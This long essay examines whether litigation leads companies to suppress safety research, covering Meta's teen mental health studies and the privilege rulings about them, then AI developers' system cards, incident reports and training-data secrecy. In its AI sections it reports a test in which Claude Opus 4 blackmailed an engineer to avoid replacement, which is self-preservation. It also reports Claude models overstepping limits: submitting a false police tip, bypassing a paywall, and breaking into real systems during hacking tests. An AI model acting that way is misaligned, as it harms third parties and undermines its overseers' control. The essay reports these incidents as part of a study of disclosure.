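Merck had to test Vioxx before selling it, but no American agency required social media companies to study their users' mental health. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and was called Facebook until October 2021, did such studies anyway. Some of its findings became public through a leak and many more through lawsuits, so its history is a good test of whether a company stops doing such research once the findings have hurt it. Former employees say that Meta restricted research on sensitive subjects. But it began doing so before the current wave of lawsuits over harm to teenagers.

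### From published studies to leaked ones

Facebook hired psychologists and other social scientists and let some of them publish. For a week in January 2012, its researchers changed the mix of cheerful and gloomy posts that 689,003 users saw, and found that the users' own posts shifted very slightly in the same direction. The study caused an outcry when it was published in 2014 because Facebook had not asked the users' permission, and the company introduced stricter internal reviews. It still published some unflattering results. In December 2017, two of its researchers wrote on its website that people often feel worse after scrolling passively. In 2019, company researchers estimated from a survey of 20,000 American users that at most 3.1% had a serious problem with their Facebook use.

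Other findings stayed inside the company until 2021, when Frances Haugen, a product manager, copied thousands of pages of internal documents. The *Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories about them that September. One slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. It added that on 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who struggled said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Facebook had a point, since people may be wrong about what caused their feelings, but readers remembered the slide, which stated the researchers' conclusion plainly.

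The company soon closed some internal discussion groups about safety to employees who didn't work on the subject. In September 2025, the *Washington Post* reported a more important change, based on documents that current and former employees had given to Congress. According to those employees, Meta changed its rules for research on sensitive subjects, including children, about six weeks after Haugen's leak. It suggested that researchers either bring in lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege would cover their discussions, or write more vaguely and avoid words such as "illegal". Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual reality division alone since the start of 2022.

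### Project Mercury

Project Mercury, the best-known of Meta's unpublished studies, ended before Haugen's leak. In 2020 Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure what happened when people gave up Facebook. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), internal documents recorded that people who stopped using it for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with others.

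In a November 2025 court filing, lawyers for American school districts alleged that Meta called off further work on the project and attributed the result to the "existing media narrative" about the company. One researcher insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that staying quiet would resemble the tobacco industry's silence about cigarettes. The plaintiffs also allege that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

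Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, and accused the plaintiffs of cherry-picking quotations. The documents were not public when the filing appeared, so this account of Mercury depends on what the plaintiffs' lawyers chose to quote.

The objection to the method is serious. Participants know that they have given up Facebook, and if they have read for years that it is bad for them, they may report feeling better because they expect to. Researchers cannot use a placebo to control for this. Every experiment of this kind has the same problem, but economists still learn from them. In a study published in 2020, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and two colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks and found a small improvement in their wellbeing.

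Meta took part in a much larger experiment before the 2020 presidential election. Academics working with the company reported in 2025 that people who left Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.06 standard deviations more on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for one week. An effect that size would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The gain for Instagram was 0.04. Meta had agreed in advance that the academics would have the final say over what they published. It had made no such promise about Mercury, so it could decide whether to publish that study after seeing the results.

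Meta therefore learned from Mercury something that outsiders were also finding, and the effect may have been small. Mercury still mattered in court because it was an experiment that the company had run itself. Most of Meta's other known studies were weaker evidence about causes. They include surveys, interviews and trials of new features, revealed through leaks, congressional testimony and lawsuits. In January 2026, a group at New York University's Stern School of Business gathered such studies in a catalogue called *Meta's Internal Research*. Arturo Béjar, who once led child safety work at the company, told the Senate in 2023 that one in eight Instagram users under 16 had reported unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. Such a survey measures how often something happens to teenagers on Instagram, but does not test whether Instagram makes them depressed. In one test, the company hid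 the counts of likes on posts and saw no change in users' overall wellbeing, a result that helps the defence as much as the plaintiffs.

### Four documents in Washington

The clearest evidence that lawyers interfered with Meta's research comes from a suit that the District of Columbia filed in October 2023 under its consumer protection law. In 2025 the District's lawyers noticed that four of the documents Meta had handed over might contain legal advice. They told Meta, which demanded them back as privileged.

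The Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes four messages that Meta researchers exchanged between November 2022 and July 2023 about advice from the company's lawyers. In two of them, researchers relayed advice to remove parts of a study showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them. Another was about lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the litigation risk. The last was about a presentation to executives on the harmful content that teenagers saw.

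Judge Yvonne Williams read the messages privately and ruled for the District on 23 October 2025. She assumed the messages were privileged and rejected the argument that Meta had waived the privilege through public statements. The District had pointed to an October 2021 interview in which Meta's head of global affairs denied that the company commissioned research and then hid results it disliked. Williams held that Meta had not revealed legal advice in such statements or made them to gain an advantage in court.

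But Williams applied the crime-fraud exception, which in Washington can remove privilege for misconduct short of a crime or fraud. The misconduct at issue was obscuring Meta's liability in a case already under way. Federal litigation over social media and teenagers had begun by 6 October 2022, five weeks before the earliest message. Williams noted that the lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their work specifically to reduce Meta's potential liability. The District needed to show only probable cause, meaning enough evidence for a reasonable person to believe misconduct had occurred, and she did not decide whether it had.

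Meta called the messages routine discussions between lawyers and their client, and said that nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*, 2025). In January 2026 Williams refused to reconsider and accused the company of trying to recharacterise the messages by "sleight of hand" (Curley, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*, 2026). She also gave a new reason, that the messages were direct evidence of the consumer fraud the District alleged.

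### Two courts in California disagree

Within ten days, two other courts had considered the same four documents and refused to apply the exception. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice quote both rulings in their brief supporting Meta. The federal court in Northern California, which was handling suits from across the country, ruled on 12 January. It too had seen a possible basis for the exception when it first read the messages, but it then questioned both sides and accepted sworn statements from the employees. It concluded that nobody had shown that Meta destroyed anything. The plaintiffs could compare the research from before and after the lawyers' advice, since both versions existed.

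The Los Angeles state court, where Judge Carolyn Kuhl was overseeing a separate group of suits, ruled three days later. It held that privilege covers a lawyer's advice about which research a company should do in future, how to describe it and whether to publish it, provided that nobody destroys evidence of the research or conceals it in litigation. The plaintiffs may tell a jury what the research found, how the company described it and that the company kept it private, but they may not show the lawyers' messages that might explain those choices.

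The courts disagreed about what counts as misconduct. In Washington, it was enough that Meta apparently took advice meant to make its liability harder to see, but the California courts required that evidence had been lost or hidden.

The Chamber and NetChoice argue that the Washington approach would cover almost any advice about legal risk, since a lawyer who helps a client avoid trouble usually makes the client harder to sue. They expect some companies to stop seeking legal advice and censor themselves more than a lawyer would have advised. They also object that Williams refused to consider Meta's sworn evidence.

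Their argument is persuasive about routine advice on guesses and careless wording. It is less persuasive about the first two messages, because Williams says the reason for removing the material was that investigators could use it, and does not mention any doubt about its accuracy. The California rule is easier for companies and judges to apply, but it does not protect against the loss that matters most for safety, which occurs when a company cancels a study before collecting any data and so has no evidence to destroy.

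Meta asked the District's Court of Appeals to step in before the case was over. The court refused in July 2026, finding no "clear and indisputable error", according to a summary by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). Because that test is hard to meet, the refusal left Williams's orders in place without endorsing her reasoning. The federal court in California kept to its own view. In May, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang made Meta produce the original version of a slide deck that its lawyers had wanted changed, but kept the lawyers' messages private, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

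### When a lawyer gives business advice

A federal ruling in August 2026 made the lawyers' position less secure, even though it left the crime-fraud exception alone. Four states had taken Meta to trial in Oakland and wanted Jason Sattizahn, a former researcher in Meta's virtual reality division, to testify that the company's lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. Meta wanted to exclude his conversations with the lawyers.

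Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to exclude the exhibits as a group and said she would consider each one separately. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) quotes her view that a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are "business advice", which privilege doesn't cover. But she protected one exhibit that consisted entirely of a lawyer's legal opinion. She also doubted that research on virtual reality was very relevant to a case about Instagram and Facebook.

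Her explanation shows what happens to a report that a lawyer has changed. Suppose a researcher writes a report, a lawyer asks for changes in a privileged message, and the company publishes the revised version. The message can stay private, but the researcher can still testify about what was in the original report, as long as that report didn't concern legal matters. David Levine, a law professor in San Francisco, told the Daily Journal that this lets courts admit the facts without exposing the lawyer's advice.

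Gonzalez Rogers noted that federal courts in her region look at the main purpose of each message, while California's state courts use a different standard. The state courts ask mainly whether the company's relationship with the lawyer was a legal one, which tends to protect more. Kuhl had restricted Sattizahn's testimony in Los Angeles. The Oakland case settled five days after the August ruling, so no appeals court will review the ruling in that case.

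### What lawyers can safely tell researchers

No federal statute requires Meta to study teenagers, so its lawyers can lawfully advise it not to start a study. The privilege rulings concern only whether the other side may read that advice. The table combines these rulings with the ordinary duties to preserve evidence and warn users.

| The lawyer's advice | Is it lawful? | What can plaintiffs use in court? |
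|---|---|---|
| Don't start this study | Yes, unless a regulator requires the study | The fact that the company didn't do it; the advice usually stays private |
| Stop or redesign a study in progress | Usually | The data so far; in Oakland and Washington, possibly the advice too |
| Reword the report but keep the original | Usually | Both versions; in Oakland and Washington, possibly the advice too |
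| Don't publish the finding | Yes, unless the company's silence or public statements mislead users | The finding and the fact that the company kept it private |
| Delete or alter the only copy | No, once the company reasonably expects a lawsuit | Possibly the advice and an instruction to presume the worst |

These are decisions by trial judges in one group of cases, and a court in another state could decide differently. The legally safest advice a lawyer can give is to cancel a study at the planning stage, because that leaves the least for a plaintiff to find, but it is also the worst advice for safety. Rewording a draft preserves the evidence only if someone keeps the first version. A company that already faces lawsuits, as Meta did, must keep it. A company that does not yet expect a lawsuit may lawfully delete it on its ordinary schedule, leaving plaintiffs only the vaguer version.

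### The verdicts of 2026

Two juries reached verdicts on successive days in March 2026. On 24 March a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had endangered children and ordered it to pay New Mexico $375 million, about 16 hours of revenue at the company's 2025 rate. State investigators had gone undercover on Meta's platforms to show how easily predators could reach children, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026).

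The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their services. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman whom the court called K.G.M., said that using Instagram and YouTube throughout her childhood had made her anxious and depressed. The jurors found 10 to 2 that both companies knew their designs were dangerous and failed to warn users. They awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70% of the harm.

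Her lawyers said that evidence of what the companies knew had persuaded the jury. The documents included Project MYST, a Meta survey of about 1,000 teenagers and their parents, which found that parental supervision had little connection with how well teenagers controlled their use of social media. That result undercut a defence based on what parents could have done. But juries don't give reasons for their verdicts, and this one also heard Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testify in person, so nobody can say which evidence mattered most.

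Kuhl denied both companies' requests for a new trial in the Los Angeles case in early June, and Meta appealed on 7 July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). YouTube said it would appeal too, and Meta said it would also appeal against the New Mexico verdict.

The main issue on appeal will probably be Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. K.G.M.'s lawyers avoided it by suing over features such as endless scrolling. Critics reply that nobody would scroll endlessly through videos of television static, so the harm must come partly from the posts. They can cite a 2025 federal appeals court decision that used Section 230 to reject a design claim against the dating app Grindr, though California's state courts don't have to follow it. Eric Goldman, a law professor who defends Section 230,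 said in Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Jury Verdicts Ignite Internet Free Speech Debates* (2026) that the trials could be "entirely vaporized". Jess Miers, another law professor, warned in the same article that companies might respond by removing any post that mentions mental health, including posts about preventing suicide.

Since March, settlements have replaced verdicts in the injury cases. The next two teenagers whose cases were due for trial settled or dropped their claims. A Kentucky school district, the first of about 1,200 to get a trial date, settled with all the companies. In October, Meta settled with two more teenagers just before and during jury selection in Los Angeles, leaving Snapchat's owner, Snap, as the only defendant in that trial, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

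The largest settlement ended the Oakland trial on 26 August, eight days after it began. Meta agreed to pay nearly all the states and territories up to about $18 billion over ten years and admitted no wrongdoing. Teenagers will get a default limit of two hours a day and a block on the apps between midnight and 6 a.m. About 70% of the money is guaranteed, an average of $1.3 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue. Meta owes the rest only if YouTube and TikTok accept similar limits and make matching payments, according to Meta (2026).

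New Mexico, which did not join the settlement, won a judgment of nearly $1 billion in August, according to *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. In October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a separate case about users' privacy and its handling of hate speech. Meta said it would appeal. If upheld, that penalty would exceed the settlement, but it had nothing to do with research on teenagers.

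### Do the verdicts punish companies for studying harm?

A company's lawyers could easily conclude that Meta would have been better off without its researchers. Half of K.G.M.'s award was punitive, and California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, which are hard to prove without evidence of what a company knew. The sum was small, but thousands of similar suits are pending. If 2,000 plaintiffs each won $3 million in punitive damages, the total would be $6 billion. EPIC points out that the states' claims also relied heavily on Meta's internal research.

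The outcomes for the other companies suggest that research was less decisive. The school districts' allegations against YouTube, TikTok and Snap were less detailed than those against Meta, according to Insurance Journal. YouTube still lost in Los Angeles, while TikTok and Snap paid undisclosed sums to avoid that trial. A thinner public record of internal research did not protect any of them, though it may have reduced the damages and settlements. YouTube's smaller share of the blame fits that explanation, but it could also reflect how K.G.M. used each service.

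Defenders of the suits can reply that juries punished Meta for contradicting its findings in public, which a company can avoid without giving up research. This argument fits the New Mexico verdict well, because state law there forbids misleading and unconscionable business practices. The penalty is up to $5,000 for each violation, and $375 million is the maximum for 75,000 violations. The argument also fits the claims that ended in the August settlement. The states alleged that Meta's research linked Instagram to depression and anxiety while the company played down the risks in public (Fortune, 2026). Section 230 is also a weaker defense when a state sues over Meta's statements about its own products, because Meta made those statements, not its users.

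Zuckerberg told Congress in March 2021 that research showed social apps could have positive effects on mental health. By then the company had the body image slide and the Mercury result. His statement wasn't strictly false, since Facebook's survey had positive results too. Meta's denial that it could quantify harm to teenage girls is harder to judge, because the plaintiffs' account of Mercury describes Facebook users in general, and Meta may have had no comparable result for them. In each case Meta could have told Congress what it had found and explained the limits of the method.

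But the reply doesn't cover the Los Angeles verdict. A claim for failure to warn requires no false statement, so a company can lose by learning about a danger and saying nothing. Meta needed to warn users, and it would probably have lost users and advertising if it had told them Instagram might worsen a girl's feelings about her body. A company that skips the research avoids that loss and leaves less proof of what it knew. I think the reply is right about what the juries punished, and the lawyers are right that research followed by silence is the most dangerous course for a company. They would be wrong to treat ignorance as safe, because outside economists could run their own experiments on Facebook users, and New Mexico's investigators could open their own accounts.

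The August settlement includes an order barring Meta from making further misleading statements about safety features (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). On its own, the order gives Meta a reason to be accurate, but Meta could comply by claiming less and continuing to do little research.

### The leak or the lawsuits?

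The dates make it less likely that lawsuits were the original cause of Meta's secrecy. Meta stopped Project Mercury in 2020, when it was reportedly concerned about the media narrative. Haugen's documents appeared in September 2021, and Meta reportedly changed its research rules within about six weeks. State attorneys general announced an investigation of Instagram that November. The first widely reported suit of the current wave came in January 2022, when a Connecticut mother sued Meta and Snap over the suicide of her 11-year-old daughter. Federal judges combined the growing number of suits that October, and the first of the four disputed messages was sent the next month.

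The restrictions therefore came after the leak but before the suits. Fear of lawsuits may still have shaped them. Anyone who read Haugen's documents in 2021 could see that they would interest plaintiffs' lawyers, and a company worried only about newspapers would have little reason to put its discussions under attorney-client privilege. Advice to avoid the word "illegal" also makes more sense as preparation for a lawsuit. By late 2022 the company's lawyers were explicit about this motive, if the researchers reported it accurately.

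It is much harder to say how much research Meta gave up. The 180 approved studies show that work on sensitive subjects continued, but they cover only one division, and without a count from before 2021 nobody can tell whether the number fell. Meta also announced cuts of about 21,000 jobs in November 2022 and March 2023, which would have reduced research even without lawsuits. There is good evidence that lawyers changed particular studies, but it is plausible, not proven, that lawsuits caused a general decline in research.

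The settlement may restore some of the lost research by placing it outside the company. Meta must help set up an independent foundation and give it data from users who consent, and it has said it will regularly measure how often teenagers encounter harmful content. An independent auditor with access to raw data and internal documents will check Meta's compliance every year for five years. However, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Jeff Allen of the non-profit Integrity Institute as saying that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Parents may then have to rely on the foundation's studies, which will cover only users who agreed to take part.

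## Have lawsuits changed what AI companies publish?

Plaintiffs' lawyers obtained Meta's research on teenagers through a leak and then discovery. AI developers publish a good deal of comparable material themselves, so plaintiffs can use it from the day they sue. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, such as submitting a sensitive form and bypassing a restriction on data that required a token or a fee. Thirty-four days later, four nonprofit groups listed incidents of this kind in their suit to stop five companies from developing more capable models.

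Anthropic left the organisations' names out of *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), saying that it wanted to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and that they had asked not to be named. But it had also notified the government agencies involved. The Philadelphia police disclosed that one of the forms was a false tip about a murder, and journalists reported that Claude had got past a paywall to reach the state of Georgia's vote counts. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs cited press reports for both incidents.

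### What plaintiffs use, and what for

The table pairs some company statements with the lawsuits that used them. Michael Lines, the plaintiff in the second row, attempted suicide in March 2025 after GPT-4o encouraged his belief that he was Jesus Christ, according to Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026).

| Statement | Suit | What the plaintiffs want it to show |
|---|---|---|
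| OpenAI's test scores for GPT-4o on self-harm, August 2025 | Raine, 19 days later | The design was unsafe and the testing inadequate |
| OpenAI's description of GPT-4o's replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous", April 2025 | Lines, June 2026 | OpenAI has admitted the defect |
| OpenAI's advertising and advice to parents | Florida, June 2026 | OpenAI deceived consumers |
| Executives' predictions of catastrophe, 2014 to 2025 | Four nonprofits, November 2026 | The companies know the danger |
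| Anthropic's filing for its sale of shares, 10 November 2026 | Four nonprofits, two days later | The harm could be too large to insure |

The scores in the first row come from the system card for GPT-5, OpenAI's report on the model's tests and risks, which included GPT-4o for comparison. According to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's ChatGPT-assisted death*, GPT-4o recognised self-harm content in 100% of single-message tests but in only 73.5% of longer conversations, which are closer to how Adam Raine used it. OpenAI published the scores about four months after Adam died, so they don't prove what it knew while he was using ChatGPT, but they suggest that it could have run the harder test earlier. That bears on the claims for defective design and failure to warn in the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*. A cautious lawyer could avoid giving plaintiffs this kind of evidence by leaving out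 the comparison.

Lines's lawyers are using an OpenAI apology that fits their case less well. It concerned an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025, about four weeks after Lines attempted suicide, and withdrew within days. The model may already have had the same tendency in a milder form, but the apology doesn't establish that. Other companies' lawyers could reasonably conclude that plaintiffs will use an apology for one version of a model as evidence about all the others.

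The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI objects to the company's reassurances, quoting its statement that safety is "core to our mission" and Altman's comparison of GPT-5 to a team of experts in the user's pocket. It also objects that advertisements didn't mention that ChatGPT can be wrong. *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (Neely, 2026) points out that the eight states that sued OpenAI in October also based their case on what the company had said about safety. A company worried about this kind of suit therefore has reason to make fewer promises and give more warnings.

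A developer that announces a safeguard may also take on a legal duty to its users that it would not otherwise have. One of Lines's claims is for negligent undertaking, under which someone who volunteers to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly.

Florida's lawyers also quoted private writing that had come out in open court in another lawsuit, as any later plaintiff can. In May 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had to read extracts from his private diary to the jury in Elon Musk's suit against the company. Within four weeks, Florida was quoting a passage about becoming a for-profit company as evidence that OpenAI had long planned to make money.

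The nonprofits rely more on executives' public warnings, which Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, calls the companies' "own alarming acknowledgments". The nonprofits quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Elon Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014. Companies can't withdraw these remarks, and another general warning would add almost nothing to the case that plaintiffs can already make from old interviews, so companies would gain little by no longer giving such warnings. A specific finding, like the 3 failures in 200 trials in the imagined landlord's case, would still add a great deal. If lawyers do make companies less candid, specific findings will probably disappear first.

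OpenAI has published at least one specific figure on at-risk users since the suits began. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15% of its users, or roughly 1.2 million people a week, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to Particle News' *OpenAI says 1.2 million weekly chats involve suicidality*. A plaintiff could use this to argue that harm to such users was foreseeable. In December 2025 Allan Brooks alleged, in Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), that OpenAI knew ChatGPT would cause psychosis in some users and gave no warning. But the figure does little to prove causation, because it counts people in distress, whom ChatGPT may have helped, harmed or not affected. OpenAI released it two months after the Raines sued, together with scores showing that its newest model handled such conversations better. The suit probably encouraged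 the disclosure, which was also useful to OpenAI's defence.

### The prediction that lawyers will demand silence

In *Behind the Curtain*, a column for Axios, VandeHei and Allen (2026) predicted in October that companies' chief lawyers would press them to be less candid, and called this "the rational legal move". They reasoned that the company that warns most honestly creates the most evidence that it foresaw the danger. They also gave defence lawyers' likely reply, that the developers spoke about the dangers often and took pains to protect people.

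Lawyers' advice to companies that use AI gives the reply some support. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy warns that jurors may treat even unexpected behaviour by an AI system as foreseeable, and recommends documenting risk controls. A company gains less by keeping no record of a danger if jurors will assume it foresaw the danger anyway.

Lawsuits could lead AI companies to publish more about their precautions and less about their failures, because a lawyer can advise both. A system card written on that advice would be long and reassuring. Its length would be little evidence of its honesty, so a reader would have to look for unflattering results.

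### What safety reports contain now

Anthropic's reports have become much longer and contain many unflattering results. Its March 2024 report on the Claude 3 models was 42 pages long. Its May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 was about 120 pages and described a test in which the model, acting as an assistant at a fictional company, learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of trials. By October 2026, Anthropic was also publishing risk reports every three to six months and separate reports on incidents.

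OpenAI published its system card for GPT-4o in August 2024, three months after releasing the model, but in August 2025 it released GPT-5 and its card on the same day. Google has been less consistent. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a card, calling the model experimental, and published a brief card about three weeks later.

Lawsuits over chatbot injuries began in October 2024 and multiplied after August 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI expanded their safety reporting while this legal risk was growing. This is evidence against a strong chilling effect but not against a weak one, since the reports might have been even franker without the suits. Companies also had other reasons to publish, including California's law on safety frameworks.

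Anthropic's search for its own failures is more telling, because a company that prefers not to know wouldn't look. After the Hugging Face incident, it used AI agents to scan about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan had missed some records, which contained a fourth break-in. Staff noticed the omission in August while preparing to share the records with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million records, flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review, and found nothing else as serious.

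Lawsuits may still discourage companies from investigating, since Anthropic had other reasons to investigate in this case. The break-ins at Hugging Face had already drawn the attention of governments and the press, and an incident would have looked much worse if a customer or regulator had discovered it first. Anthropic also markets itself on safety. But the episode suggests that an outside evaluator can make a company investigate more thoroughly.

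Outside organisations also publish information about AI models independently. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions in a hacking exercise. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) in October, at the same time as a second report from the institute. Anthropic could choose how fully to explain the incident, but the institute had already made it public.

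Disclosure is becoming less voluntary. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that after Anthropic briefed the White House, officials said AI companies must notify people affected by such incidents. Future incident reports will therefore be weaker evidence of what companies would choose to reveal.

### Tests under privilege

A developer could instead have a law firm commission its safety tests, as companies do after data breaches, and claim that the results are privileged. Some American law firms sell AI testing on these terms. For the main tests before a release, the claim would be as weak as Capital One's, because the developer needs those tests to decide whether to release the model. The developer would also usually lose the protection for any results it published. Privilege is better suited to an extra investigation, such as one into a model that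 has already hurt somebody.

No public evidence shows a frontier developer moving its routine safety tests under legal privilege, but a company that did so would have little reason to announce it. Anthropic has instead given an independent evaluator, METR, access to its work. According to Neely, six METR staff have access to Anthropic's offices, hardware and internal tools, and will publish their own risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto publication and can require redactions only in categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Anthropic's lawyers therefore have less room to rewrite a finding than Meta's reportedly had. The arrangement came after the companies promised the White House that they would work with independent evaluators, so politics influenced it more than lawsuits did.

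### Research that companies held back

Researchers have complained of restrictions on publishing at several AI companies, but the reported motives were mostly commercial. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for researchers to publish and could hold back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. Former staff said the company had blocked work that might make its Gemini model look worse than rivals, and had stopped a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT partly because publishing it might have looked like retaliation against OpenAI.

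The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025. According to *Wired*, he told colleagues that the economic research team was drifting from real research towards advocacy for the company, and others said that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's harm to jobs. Fear of lawsuits is a poor explanation for this reluctance, because a worker who loses a job to AI has no obvious claim against the developer. Such findings could, however, lead to regulation and bad publicity.

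Both accounts come largely from current or former employees, and the companies disputed both. They suggest that commercial pressure alone can hold back research, so lawyers aren't necessarily responsible when an AI company softens a paper.

### Training data

Copyright suits have had a clearer effect on what companies say about training data, the text and images a model learns from. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed its sources and their sizes, including two collections it called Books1 and Books2. When Meta introduced its first LLaMA models in February 2023, it gave the percentage of training data that came from each source and named Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books.

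Authors used both papers in court. In June 2023 two novelists, Paul Tremblay and Mona Awad, sued OpenAI, arguing that Books2 was so large, by OpenAI's published figures, that it must have come from pirate libraries. On 7 July Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Christopher Golden sued Meta, relying on its list of sources. Eleven days later Meta released Llama 2 and said only that it was trained on a new mix of publicly available data. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 was more than 90 pages long and even reported how often the hardware had failed, but it still didn't list the sources of the training data.

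The suit against Meta can't have caused the change in eleven days. OpenAI had also stopped describing its data before the authors sued. It withheld the details from its March 2023 report on GPT-4, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". But programmers had sued OpenAI over an AI coding tool in November 2022, and artists had sued the makers of image generators in January 2023, so companies could already see the risk. When The Verge asked Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, whether the company could rule out pirated material in its data, he didn't answer.

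Commercial secrecy explains OpenAI's silence better than Meta's. OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's design, as a company hiding its methods from rivals would. Meta published its model's design and let anyone download the model, but kept quiet about where the data came from. The authors' suit later brought out an internal email in which a Meta manager discussed using LibGen, a pirate library, and listed keeping its use secret as one way to limit the risk. The email also mentions Meta's position with regulators, so lawsuits weren't the only worry, but it is direct evidence of a company planning to withhold information because disclosure would cause legal and political trouble. Nobody has produced an equivalent document about AI safety research.

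Copyright law gives companies a strong reason to stay silent about what they copied. The owner of a registered work can choose statutory damages without proving any loss, normally $750 to $30,000 a work and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, and Soni's *Apple Accused of AI Copyright Infringement by SUNY Professors* puts Anthropic's maximum exposure at about $1 trillion, which is seven million times $150,000. Even at the minimum, the roughly 480,000 works in its settlement would have cost $360 million. A published list of pirated books proves most of such a case by itself, while a published safety failure proves much less because an injured person still has to show that the failure caused the injury.

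This difference helps explain how the same companies could publish more about safety and less about data. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31 between the last two editions, and the company had published no technical report for Llama 4. Training data was among the weakest areas throughout. The researchers changed many of the questions and some of the companies for the 2025 edition, so the size of the fall is unreliable. The low scores for data in 2023 show that much of the secrecy predated most of the suits.

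A company that stays silent still faces legal risk. In Lieff Cabraser's *First Amended Complaint*, authors accused Anthropic of taking steps to hide the extent of its copying, which supports a claim of wilful copying. Their case made public how Anthropic obtained its books. In January 2026, music publishers filed their second suit against the company, adding a claim that it had downloaded pirated lyrics and naming two of its founders as defendants, according to Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers File Fresh Anthropic AI Suit With Piracy Claim* (2026).

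### Deleted books and saved chats

OpenAI deleted Books1 and Books2 in 2022, about a year before Tremblay and Awad sued. Whether this was spoliation depends on whether OpenAI already expected such a suit. It told the plaintiffs that it had deleted the collections because it no longer used them, but later claimed that its reasons were privileged. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang held that OpenAI couldn't give a reason for the deletion and also claim that its reasons were privileged. She ordered it to hand over internal messages about the deletion, including some with its lawyers. She also found that most of the messages in one Slack channel, originally called "excise-libgen", weren't privileged because nobody in them had asked for legal advice. OpenAI said it would appeal.

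Meta did better in a similar dispute. The authors suing it wanted an internal document that Meta had created in June 2024, after it finished downloading books from Anna's Archive, another pirate library. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Discovery Order* (2025), Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson let Meta keep its lawyers' entries private. He refused to apply the crime-fraud exception because a client can't use advice to further a crime that is already over. But he ordered Meta to reveal the entries of a non-lawyer employee who had changed the document's status to "LEGAL_REVIEW". Hixson found that the text below that label was ordinary compliance work.

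The rulings give a developer's lawyers a practical reason to get involved early in data decisions and to keep their advice separate from the engineers' notes, but they don't give the company a reason to publish its sources. Discovery in these cases has mostly given company information to opposing lawyers, who have to keep much of it confidential. In 2024 the *New York Times*' lawyers searched OpenAI's training data on computers OpenAI controlled, and the public learned about the search mainly because OpenAI's engineers erased some of the results, apparently by accident.

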